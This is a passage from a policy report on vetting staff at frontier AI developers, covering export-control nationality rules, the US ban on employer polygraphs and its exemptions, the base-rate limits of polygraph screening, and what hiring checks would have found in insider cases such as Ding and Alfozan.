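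A former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian needs more careful screening. BIS uses her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so for civilian technology she counts as Canadian, and an exception may cover her. The arms export rules also count her former citizenship, so the State Department would treat a release of military data to her as an export to China as well. She could probably work on almost everything at the company except the weapons tests. An export questionnaire that asks only for current nationality would not reveal her former citizenship, so the developer should ask about it too, but only of foreign persons whose jobs might involve military data.

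### Whether to bar foreign staff from frontier models

Alfozan's arrest in October 2026 revived calls to keep foreign nationals away from the most capable models, although he is not charged with spying for a government. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, repeated arguments that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of extreme naivety about foreign espionage.

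Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, warned that an insider could do damage without stealing a model, using only information about a company's projects and partners. Some officials share the concern. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in a court filing that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one source of the Defense Department's dispute with the company.

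The best argument for exclusion is that private vetting is weak against the most important risk, coercion by a foreign state. A state can threaten relatives who live within its reach, so even a loyal employee may come under pressure that no background check would predict. Barring citizens of a few countries from accessing model weights is cheap and quick, and requires no judgement of anyone's character. If a stolen model could do enormous harm, a government might accept turning away many honest people to prevent a theft.

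Opponents of a bar reply that the United States leads in AI largely because it attracts foreign researchers. Just Security describes Chinese recruitment programmes that pursue top researchers, including some with no ties to China, and argues that a bar would send talent to China, the country it was meant to guard against. Mulligan called OpenAI's foreign hires a strategic asset and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. Infobae notes that arrests and convictions are rare compared with the number of foreign workers at US technology companies. This is only moderately reassuring, because undetected theft leads to no arrests and a single theft of model weights could matter more than many years without one.

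A bar on foreign nationals would also be poorly targeted. If it followed the export definition, it would miss permanent residents and naturalised citizens, whose relatives a foreign state can threaten just as easily. Extending it to permanent residents would cover more of the people at risk of coercion, but also many who have lived in the country for decades. Neither version would stop an American from selling secrets. Mulligan's proposal for faster citizenship would take researchers out of the export rules and make some of them eligible for clearances, but it would not change who their relatives are or who might recruit them.

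The effect of a bar on foreign nationals depends on what it covers. Keeping them from using frontier models at all would end many research jobs, because developers' staff use these models in their research. A bar on copying the weights would affect far fewer people. In the hypothetical company with 3,000 staff, only 40 needed direct access to the weights once the company had built a restricted interface. If a quarter of the 40 were foreign nationals, the company would have to replace ten people, who could keep working through the interface.

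The narrower bar is defensible for the most dangerous models, but a developer should not impose it alone. A citizens-only rule would probably violate section 1324b, and a rule aimed at Chinese nationals would expose the developer to claims under Title VII and section 1981. Congress or the president could create a security requirement that triggered the statutory exceptions, and could attach conditions that a company would have little reason to adopt on its own, such as individual waivers and an appeal. Until then, a developer can lawfully reduce the number of custodians and ask every candidate for those posts the same questions about foreign ties.

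## Lie-detector tests: the legal ban, its exemptions and their accuracy

An infiltrator applying to an AI developer will lie if asked about foreign contacts. US intelligence agencies try to detect such lies with the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. An examiner then infers from changes in these measurements whether the person is lying. Federal law bars AI developers from screening staff this way, and research suggests they would gain little from it.

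### What the Act forbids

Under the U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, a private employer may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test. It may not use or ask about the results of a test that someone else gave. It also may not dismiss, discipline or refuse to hire someone for refusing a test or because of a test result, or retaliate against anyone who complains about a violation.

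Congress wrote no findings into the Act about the tests' accuracy or the harm they had done, but the exemptions give some idea of what it thought. The Act banned routine screening in nearly all private businesses, but allowed polygraph tests by a few kinds of employer and in investigations of particular losses.

The Labor Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), block several ways around the ban. An employer may not connect someone to a machine it does not intend to use, or hint during an interview that it might use one. The Act protects employees whatever their citizenship, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by testing only its foreign researchers. It also covers preparations made in the United States for a test abroad, so a San Francisco developer that arranged a polygraph for someone in its London office would probably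 break the law.

A developer also could not avoid the ban by adding a clause to its employment contracts, because employees can give up their rights under the Act only in a written settlement of an existing complaint. The maximum civil penalty for a violation is now $26,262, up from $10,000 in the original statute. The employee or candidate can also sue within three years for the job, a promotion or lost pay. For a well-paid researcher, the lost pay could be far more than the penalty.

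### Which tests count as lie detectors

The ban covers polygraphs, voice-stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. It does not cover drug tests, handwriting analysis, or written and oral "honesty" tests, even if a machine scores them. A developer may therefore give candidates a questionnaire about their attitudes to theft or rule-breaking, as long as it complies with discrimination law. The ban also does not cover the staged integrity tests that RAND recommends at SL4 if they use no lie-detecting device.

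AI products are harder to classify because the regulations date from 1991. Any system that analyses stress in the voice counts as a lie detector, even if it doesn't rate honesty, so calling the product "emotion analysis" would not make it lawful. Software that rates honesty from a candidate's face or eye movements very probably counts as a "similar device". Software that scans typed answers for deceptive wording could be either a lie detector or a machine-scored honesty test, and a court would have to decide.

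AI lie detectors are already for sale. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) reported that they were entering private job interviews, where employers could not use polygraphs. A developer that buys video-interview software should ask the vendor whether the software scores honesty. The exemptions for private employers would not cover software that does, because they allow only polygraphs, which must record the heart and circulation, breathing and the skin's electrical activity.

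### Employers that may test applicants

Federal, state and local governments may test their own staff. The regulations expressly exclude contractors from this exemption, so it doesn't cover a developer that works for a government.

Companies registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration to make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs may give lie-detector tests to applicants who would have direct access to the drugs. An AI developer with a registered laboratory could perhaps use this exemption for staff who handle the drugs, but it would not cover engineers working with model weights.

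The exemption for security firms covers the protection of "proprietary information", including trade secrets and research data, but an AI developer would not qualify because at least half of the employer's revenue must come from supplying guards, armoured-car staff or alarm systems. The regulations give the example of a utility that employs its own guards and therefore does not qualify.

An outside guard company could qualify for the exemption. It could test applicants for a post guarding a room that contains only proprietary research, but normally not someone hired to guard the building's front entrance. The exemption also covers guards for computer networks with data important to national security, which might include a frontier developer's data centre. In each case only the guard company may ask for the test, and the developer may not ask about the result. The exemption therefore doesn't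 cover the people with the most access to the weights, because they work for the developer.

### Testing under a defence contract

A military contract does not allow an AI developer to give anyone a lie-detector test. OpenAI, for example, signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in 2025, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. But the national-security exemption covers only tests that the federal government administers, and under the regulations, private employers and contractors may not administer these tests.

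The government may test contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes, such as protecting against espionage or sabotage. The Defense Department's exemption covers "any employee of any contractor", while the FBI's covers only contractor employees who work on the bureau's contract. Read literally, the Act would let the Defense Department test an OpenAI engineer who works only on commercial models. But the Act does not oblige her to take the test, and the department's own rules determine whom it examines.

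Other parts of the exemption cover contractors to the main intelligence agencies, nuclear-weapons work for the Department of Energy, and contractors whose duties involve Top Secret information. None of these covers a developer with no government contract. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the June 2026 presidential memorandum that offers AI companies help with vetting. That memorandum could not extend the exemption to such a developer, because a president cannot amend a statute by memorandum.

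Even if the government tested a company's staff, the company might not learn the results. The exemption covers giving the test but does not mention the employer's use of the results, so the ordinary ban on using or asking about them probably still applies. The company would presumably learn only the government's decision, for example that an employee had lost her clearance.

### Investigating a theft of weights

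The exemption an AI developer could use covers investigations of a specific economic loss. Suppose the hypothetical company with 40 weight custodians discovers that someone copied a model to an outside server at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The engineer from earlier sections is now one of the custodians, and according to the logs, she requested access that night for a maintenance job that nobody had scheduled.

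To use this exemption, the company first needs an actual incident. Stolen trade secrets and computer data count as losses, but the federal regulations (eCFR) rule out random tests and open-ended investigations into whether thefts are happening. Accidental losses do not count, so the company could not test someone who exposed the weights by misconfiguring a server. If its controls blocked an attempt to copy the weights, the company might not be able to test anyone, because this exemption, unlike the one for drug companies, does not expressly cover potential losses.

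The company must then reasonably suspect that the particular employee was involved. All 40 custodians had access, but access alone is not enough unless only one person had it and the company has excluded other explanations, such as a break-in. Unusual access can be enough. In one of the regulations' examples, an employee authorised to open a safe from 9 a.m. opens it at 7:30, and jewellery is later found missing. The engineer's unexplained request at 2 a.m. is similar, so the company has grounds to ask her, but not the other 39, to take a polygraph.

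Next, the company must give her a written statement describing the loss, her access and the reasons for suspecting her. The statement need not identify a colleague who reported her. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign it, and she must receive it at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays. If she gets it at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the test can start no earlier than 3 p.m. on Tuesday. A guilty employee could use those four days to destroy evidence or leave the country, so the company should secure its logs and suspend her access before giving her the statement.

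During the test the engineer has these rights:

- to consult a lawyer before each phase, although the examiner may keep the lawyer out of the room during the test itself
- to read every question beforehand and stop at any time
- to refuse questions about religion, politics, race, sex or union activity
- to avoid the test if a doctor certifies that a condition or treatment might cause abnormal responses

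The questions about wrongdoing must concern the theft, so the examiner cannot ask general questions about her finances or foreign friends. The examiner must carry a $50,000 bond or equivalent insurance, hold a state licence if the state requires one, spend at least 90 minutes on the test, and give no more than five tests a day.

If an employee fails the test, the company must interview her again and give her the questions, the examiner's conclusions and the complete charts before it acts against her. It may not dismiss or discipline her because of the result, or because she refused the test, without additional supporting evidence. But the evidence it needed to request the test, showing her access and the reasons for suspecting her, is enough, so the rule protects her less than it seems to. The company could probably have acted on that evidence without a polygraph, so its main practical reason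 for using one is the chance of a confession.

The company may report a confession of a crime to the authorities, but it needs a court order or her consent to give them the rest of the results. It could not tell another AI developer that she had failed. The shared record of departures proposed in the section on banks would have to leave out polygraph results unless Congress changed the Act.

The FBI could also decide to test her in a criminal investigation. The company may give her time off to attend or let agents use a room, but it may not pay for the test or receive the results.

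The federal Act leaves stricter state laws in force, and California adds another restriction. Section 432.2 of the California Labor Code forbids private employers to demand a lie-detector test as a condition of employment. They may request one only after telling the person in writing that it cannot be required. The company could therefore ask the engineer to take the test, but dismissing her for refusing would be legally risky even if the company had other evidence.

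### How accurate polygraphs are

The standard scientific review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined the Department of Energy's use of polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories. The council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, most of them experiments in which volunteers lied about a mock crime. It concluded that tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested haven't been trained to beat them.

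Even this is probably too favourable. Volunteers in a laboratory do not risk their careers, and they are tested under more uniform conditions than real suspects are. In studies of real investigations, the examiner often knew the other evidence, and the researchers often could not independently confirm who had lied. The National Research Council found that both problems tend to make the test look more accurate than it is.

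Screening is harder than investigating a theft because the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding and has to ask general questions. Suppose a developer could ask its researchers whether they had ever disclosed confidential work. One might remember a careless remark at a conference dinner and react strongly, while another who had made the same remark might not think it counted. Only one field study directly addressed the accuracy of pre-employment screening, and it was flawed. The council also found no plausible theory linking the past conduct these tests ask about, such as drug use, to future spying.

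A polygraph measures arousal, which has many causes besides lying. Truthful people who know that others suspect them may react as liars do, and so may truthful members of stigmatised groups. This matters particularly at AI developers, where a Chinese researcher may well expect the examiner to distrust her. A trained agent may also be able to control the responses. The council found enough evidence to worry that people can learn to do this, but could not establish how often it works against an examiner who is looking for it.

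### Why most people who fail are innocent

The council illustrated the problem with 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies. It calculated the results for a test adjusted to catch most of the spies and for one adjusted to accuse few honest people.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
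| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail, and eight of them, or about one in 200, are spies. With the second, 41 people fail, and two of them are spies. The other eight spies pass and keep their jobs.

A short formula gives the share of people who fail that are guilty. Let *p* be the proportion of spies in the workforce, *s* the proportion of spies who fail, and *f* the proportion of honest people who fail. Spies who fail then make up *sp* of the workforce. Honest people make up 1 − *p* of it, so those who fail make up *f*(1 − *p*). The guilty share is:

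**sp / (sp + f(1 − p))**

For the first setting, *s* is 0.8, *p* is 0.001 and *f* is about 0.16. The top of the fraction is 0.0008 and the bottom is about 0.1606, so about 0.5% of the people who fail are spies. For spies to make up half of the people who fail, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.08%, a 200-fold reduction.

The National Research Council's table assumes a more accurate test than the council thought the evidence supported. The council's measure of accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test, and is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. The table assumes 0.90, which is close to the higher of the two reference curves, 0.81 and 0.91, that the council drew to compare 52 sets of laboratory results. At 0.81, a test that still caught eight of the ten spies would wrongly fail roughly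 a third of honest employees, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

The polygraph trade association claims a higher accuracy of 80% to 94%, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026), a Hungarian report on the Pentagon's plans. Even if the test correctly classified 94% of both liars and honest people, and one employee in 1,000 were a spy, only about 1.5% of those who failed would be spies.

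With a 16% false-alarm rate, about six of the 40 custodians would fail even if all of them were honest. The company would have to remove 15% of its most trusted staff or keep them on despite their results, and it has no better test to help it decide. Doctors can follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one, but the council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further.

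By the same formula, someone who fails a test after a theft is more likely to be guilty than someone who fails a screening test. If other evidence has narrowed the suspects to four people, one of whom is guilty, *p* is 0.25 and about 63% of those who fail are guilty. This supports the distinction Congress drew between screening and investigating a specific loss. But more than a third of those who fail would still be innocent, and the 63% figure depends on the test working as well on frightened suspects as the council assumed in its table.

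People who see a polygraph result may also trust it too much. MIT Technology Review describes Emmanuel Mervilus, who was accused of robbery and offered to take a police polygraph. He took it shortly after his mother died, and failed. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the test had swayed the jury.

### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of polygraph screening argue that it can be useful even if the charts are unreliable, because people who expect a test may decide not to steal or not to apply, and some confess during the interview. The National Research Council thought this was probably true to some extent but found no direct scientific evidence of how large the benefit is. Many confessions concern minor breaches rather than spying, but agencies may still count them as successes.

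These benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that the person believes is real. A private employer can use neither machine for screening. It is also dangerous for security officials to believe in the polygraph, because they may relax other precautions for employees who have passed. In the table's second setting, passing reduces the chance that someone is a spy only from 10 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000.

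Lie-detector tests can also deter people they are not meant to deter. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* described a draft plan to test staff at random in offices with more than 5,000 people, including contract workers. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, said the measures seemed aimed more at ensuring loyalty than at countering foreign espionage. At an AI developer, fear of the tests could discourage an employee from telling a regulator about a safety problem. It could also drive away researchers who have nothing to hide but expect a false result.

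### AI-assisted lie detection

The Pentagon hopes to improve the polygraph with better sensors and software. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* reports that it has requested about $30.3 million through 2031 for Polygraph Next, a programme that would measure people without attached sensors and use machine learning to help score the results. DCSA, which would run the programme, intends it for vetting and detecting insider threats, but has published no evidence that machine learning overcomes the polygraph's basic limits.

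The agency has since described the work more narrowly, telling Defense News that its current research does not use large language models, facial expressions or voice analysis (*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, 2026). Slides from 2021 to 2025 had described tools that would analyse speech for deception, and one showed a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant for a clearance. The agency did not say whether it had dropped other kinds of software that look for deceptive language.

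Research since 2003 gives little reason to expect accurate lie detection. According to Defense News, studies suggest that AI analysis of speech, voices or faces detects a lie about half the time, no better than a coin toss. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told the outlet that neither people nor AI systems have reliable cues to work from. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's trials of one commercial eye-tracking system had mixed results.

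Better software would also need examples of people known to have lied or told the truth about spying. Marion Oswald, a law professor quoted by Qubit, points out that nobody knows whether the results of past tests were correct. A Pentagon official told Defense News that the models learn mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers, so they could have the same weakness that the council identified in the older research. More consistent scoring would help if examiners were the main source of error, but it cannot establish whether someone's heart is racing because they are lying or for another reason.

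## What screening would have shown in known insider cases

Another way to judge hiring checks is to ask what they would have found, when they joined, about people later accused of betraying their employers. Four of the five cases below come from technology companies, three of which develop frontier AI. The fifth, about North Korean remote workers, involves employers in many industries. Two of the five cases rest on allegations that no court has upheld.

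### Workers hired under someone else's name

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at American companies, mainly to earn money for its weapons programmes. The deception begins with the application, so a hiring check has a better chance of catching it than in any of the other cases. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) describes an indictment covering more than 70 employers between 2019 and July 2025. In another scheme, workers used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026).

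The usual checks miss North Korean IT workers who apply as real Americans, because searches of criminal records and past jobs return those Americans' clean results. Lyngaas (2026), in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, reports that some conspirators used background-check firms to find people whose identities they wanted to steal. Two Americans who lent their names took drug tests for the workers, according to Help Net Security's *Five men admit helping North Korean IT workers infiltrate US companies* (2025). Other helpers accept money to appear on camera or take part in job interviews. The employer then mails a laptop to an American address, where a helper installs software that lets the worker log in from abroad.

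Staffing agencies make this worse when they vouch for workers they have not properly checked. Michael Barnhart of DTEX Systems, which works on insider threats, told Lyngaas that a growing number of agencies do so unknowingly. Developers that leave vetting to their vendors, as Anthropic did with the contractors who rated its models' outputs, are exposed to the same mistake. Prosecutors describe the victims mostly by industry, so it is unclear whether an AI developer is among them. One worker had access to a Californian defence contractor's systems for several weeks in early 2024 and obtained export-controlled technical data.

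A developer could defeat most of these tricks by meeting each new employee in person, comparing them with their documents and with a recording or photograph from the interview, and handing over the laptop at the same meeting. This costs little for office staff but more for contractors in several countries. It would not stop an agent who applies under their own name.

### Ding, Abouammo and Li

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He had come to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and had worked for several Silicon Valley companies, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A check when he was hired would presumably have found a Chinese citizen with a good degree and steady employment, like many of his colleagues.

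Linwei Ding began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment cited in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and that by early 2023 he was acting as chief executive of his own company. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

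No check in 2019 could have found a company he founded in 2023. Asking him again about outside work might have helped, but he was hiding it, and he had started copying files before the job discussions prosecutors described. A search of Chinese company records in early 2023 might have worked better than a questionnaire, but most of the uploads had already happened by then. His conduct eventually exposed him. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google's investigators questioned him in December 2023 about further uploads, then learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

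A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If federal prosecutors could not prove a link to a foreign state after searching his files, a recruiter reading a CV is unlikely to find one. A company can restrict someone's access without proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it still needs some evidence.

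Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter from 2013 to 2015 and managed its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents and received a watch worth $42,000 and two transfers of $100,000, according to the Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. They said he received the watch in December 2014, the year after he joined.

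His job involved dealing with prominent people in the region, so a check of his foreign contacts would have found ties that Twitter presumably wanted him to have. The gifts he later received were a better warning than the contacts. FBI agents questioned him at home in Seattle after he left Twitter, and he sent them a fake invoice to explain the money. A jury convicted him in August 2022. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for obstructing the investigation because prosecutors had tried him for the fake invoice in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

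Prosecutors also charged a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, with passing users' data to Saudi officials, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. When the same government recruits two colleagues, they can collude, which weakens two-person approval.

The claims against Xuechen Li are civil and much less settled. Li was one of the first engineers on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which says he joined in 2024. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had copied its trade secrets that July after accepting a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI that September. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI for good in June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports. Her ruling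 did not decide whether Li had copied xAI's files.

Even if xAI is right about Li, it could hardly have found the problem when it hired him, because the alleged copying came more than a year later, after an offer from a competitor. It would have done better to review his downloads when he gave notice. Sabah's Turkish report *Elon Musk'ın şirketi xAI'ın 'ticari sırlarını çaldığı' iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü* says Lin criticised xAI for equating a hiring company's questions about a candidate's experience with obtaining secrets. She found no evidence that Li had shared information about xAI in his interview. A developer that asks detailed questions about past work should still tell candidates not to reveal a former employer's secrets.

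### Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan in July 2025, and he became an engineering lead there. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* describes him as a Saudi citizen who had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years, and held permanent residence since 2020.

Some of his ties to Saudi Arabia were public by the time of his arrest. RAED Ventures, a venture capital firm in Riyadh, listed him as a partner, and he had joined at about the same time as a Saudi prince. On an Arabic podcast, he said the Saudi crown prince had advised him in 2016 to gain expertise in the United States before going home. It is unclear whether he already had the role at RAED when OpenAI hired him, and the podcast is recent. In 2025, OpenAI could have asked about outside roles and contact with foreign officials, but an honest answer might have sounded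 ordinary.

Prosecutors say the suspicious conduct began in August 2026, 13 months after he joined. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the complaint, he allegedly asked an AI tool about OpenAI's meeting rooms between 17 August and 16 September, including where outside partners met its staff. From 24 September, someone using his wife's chatbot account asked how to build and install a hidden recorder.

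*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 30 September an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found one in an executive conference room. It was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI called it sophisticated, although the basic hardware sold for $24. The company said it used its own AI models to identify the employee who had planted it. OpenAI's cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room eight times in September.

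On 5 October a newly installed camera recorded him looking behind the television. Security staff found a second recorder that day, in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification. Forlini regards his return to the room as a continued breakdown in security, but OpenAI was already coordinating with the FBI and may have preferred to watch him. The company dismissed him on 9 October and the FBI arrested him the same day. He, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, said they had booked the tickets beforehand.

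Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and Pernik called the allegations "wholly out of character". OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

In November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours.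 If the recorder had been in the conference room for only about two days, as investigators believe, it cannot have made all of these recordings.

Prosecutors also said Alfozan had been in contact with Saudi officials, including the communications minister, and had repeatedly asked the internal tool about OpenAI's meetings with that ministry. The contact may have been innocent, because the minister visited San Francisco in September and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted. His lawyers deny that he has "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

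In mid-November, the prosecution told the court it was "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. But on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release that day on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that the case before him was not, at present, about spying, as Hindustan Times reported in *'No spy story'*. The investigation continues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), so further charges are possible. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

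If the allegations are true, a check in July 2025 would still have found a genuine identity and an excellent CV. A review of foreign ties might have led OpenAI to keep him away from its Saudi business, but he was already not allowed to use the conference room. The cameras and the search for devices were more useful than a longer questionnaire would have been.

### The cases set against five kinds of check

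The entries for Li and Alfozan are allegations. "Nothing known" means that the public accounts cited here give no sign of a problem.

| Case | Identity | Record | Foreign ties | Outside business interests | Conduct at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean workers | Yes, at hiring, if someone compares the person with the documents | No, because the record belongs to someone else | Hidden by the false identity | Shell companies posing as US employers | Remote-access software; logins from unexpected places |
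| Ding | Nothing known | Nothing known | Chinese citizenship, which he shared with many honest colleagues | Yes, but only from mid-2022 | Uploads to a personal account; badge used in his absence |
| Abouammo | Nothing known | Nothing known | Regional contacts that suited his job | Gifts and payments from a foreign official, after hiring | Disclosure of dissidents' data |
| Li | Nothing known | Nothing known | Nothing known | Job offer from a competitor | Copying files before he left |
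| Alfozan | Nothing known | Nothing known | Saudi ties, some of them public | Role at a Riyadh firm; start date unclear | Questions about executives' meetings; visits to a room he could not use |

The record column shows almost nothing useful in any row. The columns for outside business interests and conduct at work both show a possible warning in all five rows, but most of those warnings appeared only after hiring.

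### Why the cases can mislead

The table includes only people who were hired. It omits anyone who was rejected because of a background check or who did not apply because they expected one. The cases therefore cannot show that checking records is pointless.

The sample also overrepresents clumsy insiders. Ding put Google's files in an account hosted by Google. In the order acquitting him of espionage, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, however, Chhabria called it systematic and brazen. Someone who memorises a training method and describes it in conversation leaves much less for investigators to find. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told Mint that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right that most insiders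 go undetected, but his ratio is a guess, and he benefits if companies believe it.

After an arrest, it is also easy to mistake a role at a foreign firm or a wish to return home one day for a warning sign, but many loyal immigrants have both. Because thieves are rare, a company that rejected anyone for either would mostly turn away honest people.

Investigators make this mistake too. Federal prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a scientist in Tennessee, of hiding his links with a Chinese university from NASA, which had funded his research. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the judge acquitted him after finding no evidence that he intended to deceive the agency. His lawyer said the FBI had been under orders to look for Chinese espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist". Where investigators look also affects which cases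 appear in a table like the one above, so two Saudi cases and one Chinese case are no basis for estimating how risky either nationality is.

A company could test whether the warnings it now sees in a hiring file are the product of hindsight. It would mix the hiring file of someone it later dismissed for theft with the files of 50 people who joined in the same year, then ask experienced reviewers to pick out the thief. If they do no better than chance, the warnings were probably not visible at the time.

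### Conclusions that hold up

Record checks are weak against stolen identities whether or not the North Korean cases are representative. If the company never confirms that the applicant is the person named in the documents, a deeper search only produces more information about the wrong person. Any undetected cases would make this problem larger.

The cases, particularly Ding's, also support the earlier point that a hiring check can find only what already exists. Five cases are too few to show what proportion of insiders turn after joining, but they do support repeating the screening questions after hiring, which the next section discusses.

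Even allowing for both warnings, immigration status would have been a poor screening criterion in these cases. Ding was not yet a permanent resident when Google hired him, but he became one in 2021, before his first known upload. Export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so by then a bar on foreign persons would have missed him, as it would have missed Alfozan.

Rules about specific conduct are less prone to hindsight bias than judgements about someone's background, because a company can write them before it knows who will break them. Running an undisclosed company or lending someone a badge is a breach regardless of the employee's nationality, and few honest employees do either. It is much less certain how many insiders such rules would catch, since a careful one would avoid obvious breaches.

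None of these people is known to have taken model weights, so the cases are better evidence about engineers with ordinary access to code, documents and offices than about the few custodians who would get the most intensive vetting under the SL5 Standard.

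## One-time hiring checks and continuous evaluation

Most of the warning signs in the cases above appeared after hiring. A developer with a limited budget therefore has to divide it between checking candidates and noticing changes among the people who already work there. The US government now monitors about four million people through continuous automated searches of records, which it calls continuous vetting, and has almost stopped reinvestigating them on a schedule.

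### How continuous vetting replaced reinvestigation

Under the old system, people with clearances went through a new background investigation every five to ten years, depending on their clearance level. If someone's circumstances changed at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the next investigation would be five years away on average. Federal Times' *All DOD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) describes an employee wanted for attempted murder, about whom DCSA received an alert five and a half years before the employee's next review.

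The change came through Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of government vetting that began in 2018. A 1995 executive order still requires periodic reinvestigation, as Jones explains in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site. Since 2017 the order has also required continuous evaluation. In 2020 the officials in charge decided that enrolling staff in an approved continuous vetting programme satisfies the reinvestigation requirement. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations from January to March 2025 and only 73 from April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

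Smith (2026), in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that contractors' staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. The updates keep record searches accurate, because a search under an old name or address can miss the person's records or return someone else's.

### From an alert to a decision

*Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* lists seven kinds of data that the automated checks cover: eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, and commercial data. Agencies can add their own information, for example from monitoring computer use. The government is also enrolling contractors' staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that monitors criminal records. Enrollment started with people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, according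 to the minutes of an advisory committee on contractor security, NISPPAC (2026).

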